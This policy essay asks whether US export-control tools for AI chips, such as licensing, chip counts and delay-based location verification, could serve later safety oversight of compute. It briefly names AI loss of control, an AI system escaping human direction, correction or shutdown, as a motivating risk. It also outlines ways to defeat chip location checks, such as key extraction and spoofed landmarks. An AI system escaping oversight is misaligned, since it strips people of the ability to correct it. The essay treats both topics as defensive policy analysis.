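# Export-control enforcement tools as groundwork for safety oversight of AI computing power

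## What the tools were built for and what safety oversight needs

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI systems, to China and some other countries. To enforce the restriction, officials and companies have to work out where chips go after a sale, who owns or controls each customer, and how much computing power that customer ends up with.

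Safety oversight may require much the same information as export enforcement. It means government or international checks meant to prevent severe harm from AI, whoever develops it. Such harm includes loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Some researchers hope that export-enforcement tools can later be used for safety oversight.

### Compute and its units

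Training an AI model requires an enormous number of multiplications and additions. AI chips do many of these operations at once, and developers link thousands of chips in a data centre to train a single model. In this field, "compute" means both the computing power and the chips that supply it. Compute governance is the attempt to steer or oversee AI development by controlling or monitoring compute.

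One step of this arithmetic is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip is measured in FLOP per second. Multiplying the rate by the time gives the total. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the total shows how much work a customer has done over a period, while the rate shows the customer's capacity at a given moment.

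US export rules use a measure of speed called total processing performance, or TPP. It is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 300 × 16, or 4,800, and so does a chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If a chip can work at several lengths, its TPP is the highest result. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of roughly 15,800.

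These units can be used to compare rules that look unrelated. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Under a US rule of November 2026, data centres abroad need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP of capacity to Chinese and certain other companies, which is about the peak performance of 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second. A cluster of that size running at its peak would take about 154 days to reach the European threshold. Real clusters run below their peak, and at an assumed 40 per cent of it, reaching the threshold would take a little over a year.

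### Why compute attracts regulators

Compute is harder to hide or copy than algorithms, which can be emailed, or trained models, which can be carried across a border on a hard drive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, gives three reasons from earlier work for governing compute. Training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can keep people from getting advanced chips by controlling their sale. Laws can also specify an amount of compute in FLOP, although FLOP are only a proxy for what a model can do.

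It also helps that very few firms can manufacture the most advanced chips. A government with influence over those firms can attach a requirement to nearly every chip during manufacturing. This advantage fades further down the supply chain, where chips are much harder to count than at the factory. Some of Nvidia's chips go straight to the final customer, but others pass through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few large distributors that supply resellers. Avellar and Grunewald describe the resellers as numerous, mostly small and spread around the world.

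Ansari argues that the window in which concentrated manufacturing makes hardware rules workable is already narrowing, and lists more efficient algorithms and training spread over several sites among the threats to compute oversight. Fixed thresholds also become outdated, because the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. Avellar and Grunewald concede that some of the most worrying uses, including weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of compute. Monitoring compute is therefore better suited to detecting the largest training runs than to catching every dangerous one.

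### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces controls on civilian goods that also have military uses. Its rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). When BIS adds a type of chip to its control list, a company that wants to ship the chip to certain destinations or customers must first apply for a licence, and BIS decides on the application under a review policy it has already announced.

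That review policy matters as much as the control list. Under a "presumption of denial" an applicant should expect a refusal; under "case-by-case" review, BIS weighs each application on its merits. The controls of October 2022 applied a presumption of denial to most advanced chips bound for China. In January 2026 the government changed its view of who should have Nvidia's H200, though the chip itself was unchanged. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) switched to case-by-case review for exports of the H200 and its equivalents to China and Macau.

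The licence requirement still applies after a chip leaves the United States. It covers reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country, so a reseller in Singapore can break US law. Nvidia and the server builders, however, are liable for what a reseller does only if they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert the chips. A company that sees warning signs must ask questions, and it cannot escape liability by choosing not to look. Much of the enforcement effort therefore goes into establishing what a seller knew or should have known about a buyer.

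A chip's destination doesn't reliably show who gets it, because a Chinese company can buy through a subsidiary in another country. The rules therefore also use a headquarters test, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is based. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

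A company that fails the headquarters test could still rent computing power through remote access. Remote access generally means using the computing power of chips in another company's data center without receiving the chips, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had earlier advised that this service fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. In November 2026, it changed its position and issued a rule that, according to its announcement (BIS, 2026), is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries.

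The main dates are these:

- October 2022: BIS, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), brings in licence requirements for exports to China in stages, with chip-making equipment covered from 7 October and advanced AI chips from 21 October.
- 29 January 2024: BIS, in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), announces a proposal that US cloud providers identify their customers.
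- 15 January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips, with BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) giving 15 May as the date for compliance.
- 13 May 2025: BIS suspends the AI Diffusion Rule before companies have to comply, as Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) records.
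- 19 November 2026: the remote-access rule takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Officials have justified the controls by pointing to particular foreign users. In 2022 BIS cited China's military modernisation, nuclear weapons and surveillance of its citizens. The 2024 cloud proposal concerned foreign hackers, including any who might train large AI models on American servers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation by countries of concern. (Because of an executive order, the 2026 text uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier ones used "Artificial Intelligence"; the technology is the same.) Commercial and strategic rivalry is also a factor. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves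 to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes the ban on selling China the most advanced chips as a way to keep an edge.

### Export enforcement as a testing ground

Avellar and Grunewald wrote their study to guide officials who want to enforce export controls better, and covered only methods that could be running in about a year. They also see a longer-term use for these methods. They argue that as AI systems grow more capable, states may need agreements to coordinate safety measures, and that such agreements will not work without credible monitoring. Export enforcement has value of its own in the meantime, and it offers "an opportunity to test the mechanisms that could support broader AI agreements".

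The argument has considerable merit. A method for showing that a chip is in Thailand works the same way whether an export licence or a treaty requires the chip to be there. Using the method to enforce export licences would expose forged documents, faulty equipment and unforeseen costs before anyone had to rely on a treaty. Avellar and Grunewald add that smuggled chips are hard to trace or recover, so each successful diversion now adds to the compute that a future inspector would not know about. They also do not overstate their case. A test can fail, and a failure would be useful to the people drafting an agreement.

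Passing an export-control check may not show that a chip is being used safely. Avellar and Grunewald define verification as obtaining information that shows, with high confidence, whether someone has violated export controls. By that standard, a chip in its permitted place with its permitted owner is usually compliant, whatever model the owner is training. Officials use the tools to find chips that have reached a rival, whereas a safety overseer would be looking for dangerous development anywhere, including in the laboratories of friendly companies.

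Suppose a data centre in Malaysia wants to buy advanced chips and rent the equivalent of 800 H100s to a Chinese company. A supplier who knows of the plan needs a licence, because the capacity exceeds 12 million TPP and the customer fails the headquarters test. Now suppose an American company fills the same building with 80,000 H100s to train the most capable model in the world. The November 2026 rule added a general licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, but BIS exempted chips destined for companies headquartered in the US if certain reports are filed. If the American company builds in Ohio instead, there may be no export.

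The remote-access rule specifies an amount of compute, but the amount matters only for companies that fail the headquarters test. A safety overseer would more likely want a plain compute threshold, which applies a rule to anyone who uses more than a set amount of compute, such as the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The two jobs also differ in who the inspector has to catch. When Avellar and Grunewald rate how hard their methods are to evade, they consider state-linked buyers, businesses hiding behind shell companies, and brokers who sell to forbidden destinations. They acknowledge that most of the methods depend to some degree on trusting the exporter or the chip's owner. BIS can accept some reliance on trust because it can refuse the next licence to a company that lies. Two rival governments checking each other under a treaty would have less reason to trust each other and, quite possibly,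 fewer penalties to threaten.

Ansari objects on engineering grounds that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty, such as counters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, are also the least developed. Export controls alone do not fill this gap. They depend on someone being able to check who is using a chip and for what after the sale, detect its diversion through third countries, and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power. In Ansari's assessment, the controls provide none of these abilities. The November 2026 rule has since put a legal limit on renting, but enforcing that limit still requires someone who can tell when a company exceeds it.

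So the testing-ground claim is strongest for the question of where chips are and weakest for the question of what a lawful owner does with them. How much carries over depends on which part of an overseer's work one has in mind. There are at least nine parts:

1. Set conditions on chip owners. An overseer needs the legal power to make owners accept duties in return for having the chips. An export licence gives BIS that power over chips that go abroad.

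2. Find the chips. Owners can resell them, move them or add them to a larger cluster. Location verification, any method of confirming where a chip is after it has been sold, is the export-control answer.

3. Identify the users. The company that owns a data centre is often not the one training models in it, so cloud providers would have to establish who their customers are, who owns them and what they intend to do. Banks know this kind of duty as know-your-customer, or KYC.

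4. Count capacity. A developer can divide its work among several providers and stay under the limit at each. Someone has to add up the parts.

5. Check what the chips compute. The remote-access rule already raises this problem in a small way, because BIS exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend things. An official who wants to police the exemption must be able to tell a recommender system from other work on the same chips.

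6. Staff the inspections. Records need readers and server racks need visitors, and the number of sites grows with the industry.

7. Reach domestic developers. If the most dangerous system in the world is under development in California, a law about shipments to Shanghai gives an overseer little purchase on it.

8. Be believed by other governments. The 2022 controls were unilateral, and BIS answers to Washington alone. Other states would want evidence that they could examine for themselves, especially if the evidence cleared an American company or accused one of theirs.

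9. Keep political support. Less than four months separated the publication of the AI Diffusion Rule from its suspension, with a change of president in between. Inspectors need years to build up records and skill, so the rules behind them would have to outlast the government that wrote them.

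## Setting worldwide conditions: the AI Diffusion Rule and its rescission

The AI Diffusion Rule was the US government's only attempt to attach conditions to advanced AI chips almost everywhere outside the United States. Exporters already needed licences for some countries and for companies that failed the headquarters test. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS extended the licence requirement worldwide. A shipment of H100s to Norway or Nigeria would have needed a licence or one of the rule's exceptions, though on very different terms for each country.

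### Country groups and chip limits

The regulatory text, available as an unofficial copy in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sorts countries into three groups. The first consisted of the United States and its close allies, namely Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. BIS would presume approval for these allies and denial for the second group, Macau and the D:5 countries. All other countries, including Poland, India and Saudi Arabia, formed a middle group, for which BIS would presume approval until the country reached a fixed limit and refuse applications after that.

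Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a buyer's terms depended on where it was headquartered as well as where it was located, so a Polish company planning a large data centre in Germany would not have qualified for Germany's terms.

The limit for each middle-group country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. At 15,800 TPP per H100, that is 50,000 chips, the figure given in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

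At 16 bits, 50,000 H100s have a combined peak of about 4.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second. A company running all of them in a single cluster at 40 per cent of peak would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about six days and do about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP of training in three months. In practice many buyers would have shared the allocation, but a country could have hosted a training run fifteen times the European threshold without exceeding its limit. The limit would have slowed a country's growth as an AI power, but it could not be used to judge what was safe to train there.

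The allocation was also not a firm ceiling. A government that gave the United States assurances about export controls and security could have its allocation doubled. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count towards it. Small orders did not count either, because BIS counted only licensed chips and a licence exception let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

Another exception let buyers both located and headquartered in the group of close allies receive chips without a licence if they signed a one-time certificate. They promised not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The supplier had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer's chips reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s. A separate exception, called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, let chip manufacturers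 move chips between factories and warehouses, but they had to count the chips entering and leaving each site.

### Conditions on data centres

BIS also offered the Data Center Validated End User programme for larger projects. A validated end user is a buyer that BIS has vetted in advance, so suppliers can ship to it without applying for a licence each time. BIS opened this status to data centres in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule later divided it into two kinds of authorisation.

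A company based in a close ally could apply for a universal authorisation to build in any country outside D:5 and Macau. It could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

Companies from other countries could apply for national authorisations, each covering one country. Each company's allowance per country was set to grow from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to about 5.06 billion in 2027, or roughly 320,000 H100s. The 2027 allowance was more than six times the country's ordinary allocation and did not count against it.

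In return, the companies had to accept close supervision. Their security had to be comparable to what the US government expects of cloud providers that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify it every year. Server areas could not have windows. Each site needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. Companies also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips and mechanisms to detect tampering.

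Twice a year, authorisation holders had to send BIS a chip count for each facility, including chips they had lost, broken or resold. Holders of a national authorisation also had to list their current customers. BIS could examine records on site. Holders of a universal authorisation had to give notice 180 days before shipping chips to a new location. Applicants for a national authorisation had to explain how they would verify that chips had not left the country. The rule suggests using "ping times to nearby secure servers", the time a signal takes to reach a server and return.

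### The first export control on model weights

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without paying to train it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have imposed the first US export controls on weights (Mondaq, *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, 2025).

Exporting controlled weights to any country would have required a licence, and BIS would have presumed denial for users based outside the allied group. An exception let companies from that group store weights in most other countries if the building met the main security conditions. The control also covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on US-controlled chips. If a cloud provider helped a customer from outside the group train such a model, BIS treated that as a warning sign, and the provider had to ask whether the customer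 intended to export the model.

BIS did not control published weights. It also exempted any unpublished model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published one, so the control would have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved. This makes sense for an export agency, which gains little by requiring a license for a model when anyone can download an equally capable one. The rule is awkward for a safety overseer, because a dangerous capability remains dangerous after a developer publishes the weights.

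Validated companies could not train a controlled model outside the allied countries without permission. They could fine-tune, or further train, a finished one there if this took no more than 25 per cent as many operations as the original training. They could also sell access to finished models. The control mostly restricted where the largest training runs took place.

### What a safety overseer could have used

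If BIS had kept the rule and a safety overseer had inherited it, the worldwide licence requirement would have been its most useful part. A foreign buyer who wanted many thousands of advanced chips would have had to obtain a licence or an authorisation, or sign a certificate, and the overseer could have added safety duties to any of these.

The chip counts would also have helped, and they included computing power inside the United States even though this was an export rule. To show that half of its computing power was in the United States, an American cloud company had to count what it had there, so the reporting terms covered a company's total compute in all destinations except Macau and the D:5 countries. But these duties applied only to companies that wanted the authorisation, so a developer that built only in the United States could ignore them.

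Protecting model weights matters for safety because a thief can run a stolen model out of overseers' sight. The rule also set a useful precedent by requiring validated companies to ensure that nobody, wherever they came from, used their chips for human rights abuses or the repression of democracy. A duty to prevent dangerous training could have taken a similar form, though checking compliance would have been harder.

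The country ranking would have been much less useful, because BIS based it on the risk of diversion and misuse. South Korea's place on the list, for example, didn't show that a laboratory in Seoul was more careful than one in Warsaw. The ranking could still have helped if it had kept the largest training runs in 19 places, because a safety agreement would then have needed fewer governments. But the rule imposed no safety duties on those governments and did not restrict what their developers trained at home.

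Above all, the rule did not regulate an American company training its own model in the United States. Even for validated data centres, the conditions on use covered the place of training, the storage of weights and harmful customers, but did not require a developer to test its model before continuing to train it. An overseer would have inherited good records and strong security measures, but no authority over the leading laboratories' work in the United States.

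### The reasons BIS gave

*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS's official publication of the rule, first describes risks from "malicious actors". Its examples are advanced military and intelligence uses, chemical and biological weapons made by people without specialist training, cyber operations and mass surveillance. In each example, a state or a person uses a working model to do harm, and none involves loss of control. BIS also cites a statutory duty to maintain American technological leadership, and says that trusted users could use AI in healthcare, education and food supply.

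In the BIS announcement, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule was meant to keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries while spreading American AI elsewhere.

In its comment to BIS, *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on catastrophic risks from AI, connects the rule to those risks and to a possible coordinated pause in dangerous AI development. MIRI also urges BIS to consider progress in algorithms and to look beyond pre-training, the long first stage of training a model. The comment is dated 14 May 2025, one day after BIS announced that it would abandon the rule.

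### Objections and replies

Governments in the middle group objected strongly to their ranking. The list of close allies included ten members of the European Union and left out 17, so the rule divided the single market. A spokesperson for the European Commission said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. He argued that EU countries cooperated closely with Washington on security and should be able to buy chips without limits.

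Nvidia and its competitor AMD argued that countries unable to get enough American chips might turn to China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that 120 nations had learned they could not necessarily count on American suppliers. The Trump administration's Commerce Department later called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* records, and said it would stifle American innovation.

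The Biden White House had answered some of this in advance, saying that a limit of 50,000 chips would leave plenty for foreign governments, hospitals and local businesses, and that governments could double the limit by aligning their policies with Washington's. Some AI companies publicly supported the rule, according to Mondaq, while other prominent ones said it burdened American business without addressing the security problem.

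It is unclear how soon buyers could have switched to Chinese chips. In May 2025, Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reported that users of Huawei's Ascend chips had complained of poor connections between chips, and that some Huawei employees had raised concerns about the performance of the company's software. Poor connections are a serious handicap in a large cluster, where thousands of chips must exchange data constantly. These reported problems are weaker evidence of what buyers might have done after several years of limits.

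The White House had no good answer to the Commission, because even a larger allocation would have restricted Poland's purchases more than Germany's. This matters for oversight because inspectors abroad depend on local officials for access to sites and records. BIS was asking governments for that kind of cooperation while telling them that it trusted their neighbours more.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

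On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS said it was starting to rescind the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents issued with the announcement, covering chips used to train AI models, diversion, and advanced Chinese chips. BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The administration planned to negotiate chip access country by country. Within hours of the change, Nvidia and AMD announced large deals with Saudi Arabia.

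The formal notice did not come for 18 months. In mid-2026 the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) noted, though BIS was not applying it. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to judge the compliance risk for themselves. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the press release announcing the change was itself legally a rule.

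BIS did draft a replacement. It sent a text for White House review on 26 February 2026, and Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported its withdrawal in mid-March. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, which drew on Reuters, the draft set conditions by the size of a project:

- Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s, a newer Nvidia chip, would get faster approval.
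- Medium-sized projects would need clearance before applying for a licence. Their operators would have to disclose how they used the infrastructure and admit American inspectors.
- A company with 200,000 GB300s or more in one country would probably have to negotiate with Washington directly. Its government would have to give security assurances, and the company would have to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

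In one respect, the draft was better designed for safety than the AI Diffusion Rule, because duties rose with the amount of compute and included inspections. But the investment requirement was unrelated to safety and could have doubled a buyer's costs. The draft still covered only foreign projects, and an American official told Reuters that it had never got beyond an early stage.

The long delay also cast doubt on an older control aimed at China. In 2023 BIS had required licences for advanced chips going to companies that failed the headquarters test. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, to another section of the EAR (Holland & Knight, 2026). Once BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS confirmed that it did in guidance issued on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the suspension. Crowell & Moring's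 *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says the guidance closed an ambiguity that the rollback had created.

BIS finally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that restricted remote access. That document states that the rule "has never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA reported. BIS removed most of it, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026):

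- the three country groups and their allocations;
- the control on model weights, including weights produced abroad;
- the exceptions for close allies and for small orders;
- the Data Center Validated End User programme, with its security conditions and chip counts, although that programme had existed before the rule.

Gayed (2026) adds in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that BIS deleted the warning to cloud providers about training controlled models for foreign customers.

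The older, general validated end user programme survived, as did the exception for chip manufacturers. BIS also kept a provision that makes advanced chips produced abroad with American technology subject to US export rules wherever they are going. Morrison Foerster considered BIS's decision to keep this worldwide reach while dropping the rest a major development. This provision may be the most valuable remnant for an overseer because it preserves a legal connection to chips made in Taiwan and sold in Europe, although BIS now attaches far fewer conditions to them.

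A worldwide licence requirement is no longer the norm. Before November 2026, the controls covered about 40 countries, plus companies from restricted countries wherever they operated, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule added only five countries.

Both the AI Diffusion Rule and its replacement are interim final rules, which an agency can put into force before considering public comments. This let BIS act quickly in January 2025. It also meant Congress had not voted for any of the conditions, and an announcement was enough to stop them. The first half-yearly reports from data centres would have been due that July. BIS never tested the system, so nobody learned whether companies would have counted their chips honestly or whether officials could have checked the figures.

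BIS had also made the reporting and security duties vulnerable by putting them in the same rule as the country ranking and chip limits. Foreign governments and chipmakers complained mainly about the ranking and limits, but the rescission also ended the requirements to report chip counts and protect model weights. An overseer would do better to put reporting and security duties in a separate rule, or preferably a statute, so that they could survive a dispute over who may buy how many chips.

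## Finding the chips: location verification

An overseer can start tracing exported chips with their shipping documents, but smugglers forge those. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of AI servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a smuggled shipment may be a handful of chips or 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

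Location verification relies on the chip itself. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists three main approaches: satellite positioning built into the chip, timed signals known as pings, and geofencing, which limits what a chip can do outside set boundaries. Satellite positioning is poorly suited to data centres because the signals are weak indoors and an owner could feed the receiver false ones. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by Brass and Aarne, found timed signals the most promising method, and the AI Diffusion Rule had suggested them too.

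### How a reply limits a chip's distance

Delay-based verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It has five steps:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret cryptographic key in each chip and keeps a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that a message was signed with the secret one, but cannot sign messages with it. Advanced AI chips already have such keys and use them for attestation, the cryptographic proof of a chip's identity.

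2. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge. This is a random number that the server has never used before, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.

4. The server checks the signature and measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply.

5. The server multiplies half of that time by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip can be.

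Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a landmark server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 5 milliseconds after sending it a request. The signal can travel at most 1,000 km there and back in that time, so the chip is within 500 km of the server. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is some 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds even over a straight cable.

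The signature is essential. A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to receive the challenge, but that computer could not sign it. It would have to forward the challenge to the chip in Shenzhen and wait for the answer, which would increase the measured time.

The chip is probably much closer than 500 km, because cables bend and equipment along the way adds delay. A cautious verifier would allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300,000 km per second. That raises the limit to 750 km, which still excludes Shenzhen.

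A circle with a 500 km radius around Singapore also includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra. This hardly matters to an export official who only needs to know that the chip is not in China. The official can narrow the area by using several landmarks, since the chip must lie where their circles overlap. Landmarks must also be closer together near a restricted border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the chip replied within about 1.4 milliseconds.

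A slow reply doesn't show where a chip is, because delay can always be added. Even a chip next door to the landmark may take 60 milliseconds to reply if the network is busy, its traffic takes an indirect route, or its owner delays the reply. A missing reply doesn't show where the chip is either, since the chip may be broken, switched off or disconnected. The test can therefore rule out smuggling but cannot prove it. Still, an owner who says a chip is in Singapore should eventually be able to produce a fast reply, and a long run of failures would give BIS a reason to investigate.

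### Cost, and the ways it can fail

A rudimentary version of the method has already worked on Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the chips have the necessary communication hardware, so Nvidia would only need to update their firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip. Someone would also have to set up landmark servers near the main data-centre hubs. Avellar and Grunewald expect chip manufacturers to do both.

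They put the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, citing Brass and Aarne's study for both figures. IAPS's summary of that study gives a lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up a software-only scheme and maintain it for several years. The two estimates may assume networks of different sizes. Even the highest figure, $12.5 million a year, comes to only $125 per chip per year if spread over 100,000 chips, or $12.50 over a million. None of these figures appears to include the cost of staff to follow up suspicious results.

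The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, has compared the main options. Its researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen found timed signals and physical inspections to be the best. A companion cost-benefit analysis, summarised in CSET's *export controls*, rated timed signals the more cost-effective and favoured combining them with small numbers of inspections. That combination makes sense because timed signals can clear a chip of suspicion but can't prove that its owner broke the rules. If most chips reply quickly, inspectors can concentrate on the rest.

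The method's weakest point may be the key, because a thief who extracted it could answer challenges from a computer in Singapore while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip could potentially extract the key. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of AI chip Nvidia sells.) They propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their proof of concept re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. They say they want to reduce the risks of unauthorised development of advanced AI, so for them the technique is already a safety tool.

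An adversary might also interfere with the measurement. Avellar and Grunewald note that unusually fast private connections could make a chip seem closer than it is. No connection can beat the speed of light, but this trick can work if the verifier allows generous time for slow internet routes. An adversary who controlled a landmark server could falsify its timings. To counter such interference, Avellar and Grunewald recommend more landmarks near high-risk places and a central registry that ties each chip to a declared site.

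Location verification provides no information about a chip from the time it leaves the factory until someone installs and connects it, because landmarks cannot time a chip that is offline. A smuggler can divert the chip in that period. Its failure to come online is at least a warning if BIS has a registry showing that the chip exists and where it should be, but without one nobody would notice.

For offline chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If an owner had secretly sold a tenth of 10,000 chips, a request for 30 would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of the missing ones. If the owner had sold only one in a hundred, BIS would have to request about 300 chips for a similar chance.

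Avellar and Grunewald argue that such requests would add little to the work of data centres, which already replace failed chips. The supercomputing centre they cite replaced about 0.45 per cent of its chips each year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year. Adding 30 requests would bring the total to 75, and adding 300 would bring it to 345, so the burden is light only if BIS takes very small samples or is looking for very large thefts.

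Avellar and Grunewald point out that a method is useful to export enforcement if it makes evasion more expensive. Even an imperfect check can do this, and a slower, costlier supply of smuggled chips holds a rival back. Gaps in coverage matter more for safety oversight. If a system accounted for 95 per cent of a million H100s, the missing 50,000, gathered in a single cluster, could still pass the European training threshold in about six days.

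### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of verification compulsory for exported AI chips. The version introduced in 2025 called for location verification within 180 days, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. That version also required reports of diversion. The Commerce and Defense departments would then have studied stronger features, such as protection against tampering or the ability to slow a chip down, and could have made them compulsory within two years.

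The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Secretary would have a year, instead of 180 days, to ensure that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism", a broader term than location verification that also covers periodic audits. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern".

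The bill would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated the cost of the committee's text in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). It expects BIS to need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees to write rules, process licence applications and prepare reports. At an average of $240,000 a year each, they would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Some companies that don't need a licence would have to supply information. CBO expects their combined cost to stay below $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a major burden on business.

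In late June the bill's Republican sponsor proposed adding another version to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, accepts four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the chip's approved destination;
- periodic statements that every chip is accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the Secretary considers reliable, with American companies also certifying that they keep the chips under continuous, secure control;
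- timed signals to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method that the Secretary finds can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

The first option is also in the committee's text. Rehman, who claims no legal background, sensibly objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, and an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can hide the evidence.

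Both texts set a one-year deadline, but they differ in how much they require. The committee wanted reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's amendment requires it only to the extent consistent with recommendations the Secretary must send Congress within 210 days. A Secretary who disliked the idea could recommend weak checks and then require nothing stronger. The Secretary could also waive the requirements on grounds of American competitiveness and national security, after showing that other export powers had not dealt with foreign competition and giving Congress 30 days' notice.

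Under the amendment, the final rule "may", but need not, require companies to inform BIS if a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted after a reasonable time for checks or repairs. This is a good trigger for a report because it does not require a company to prove that a chip was in China, which a slow reply cannot do.

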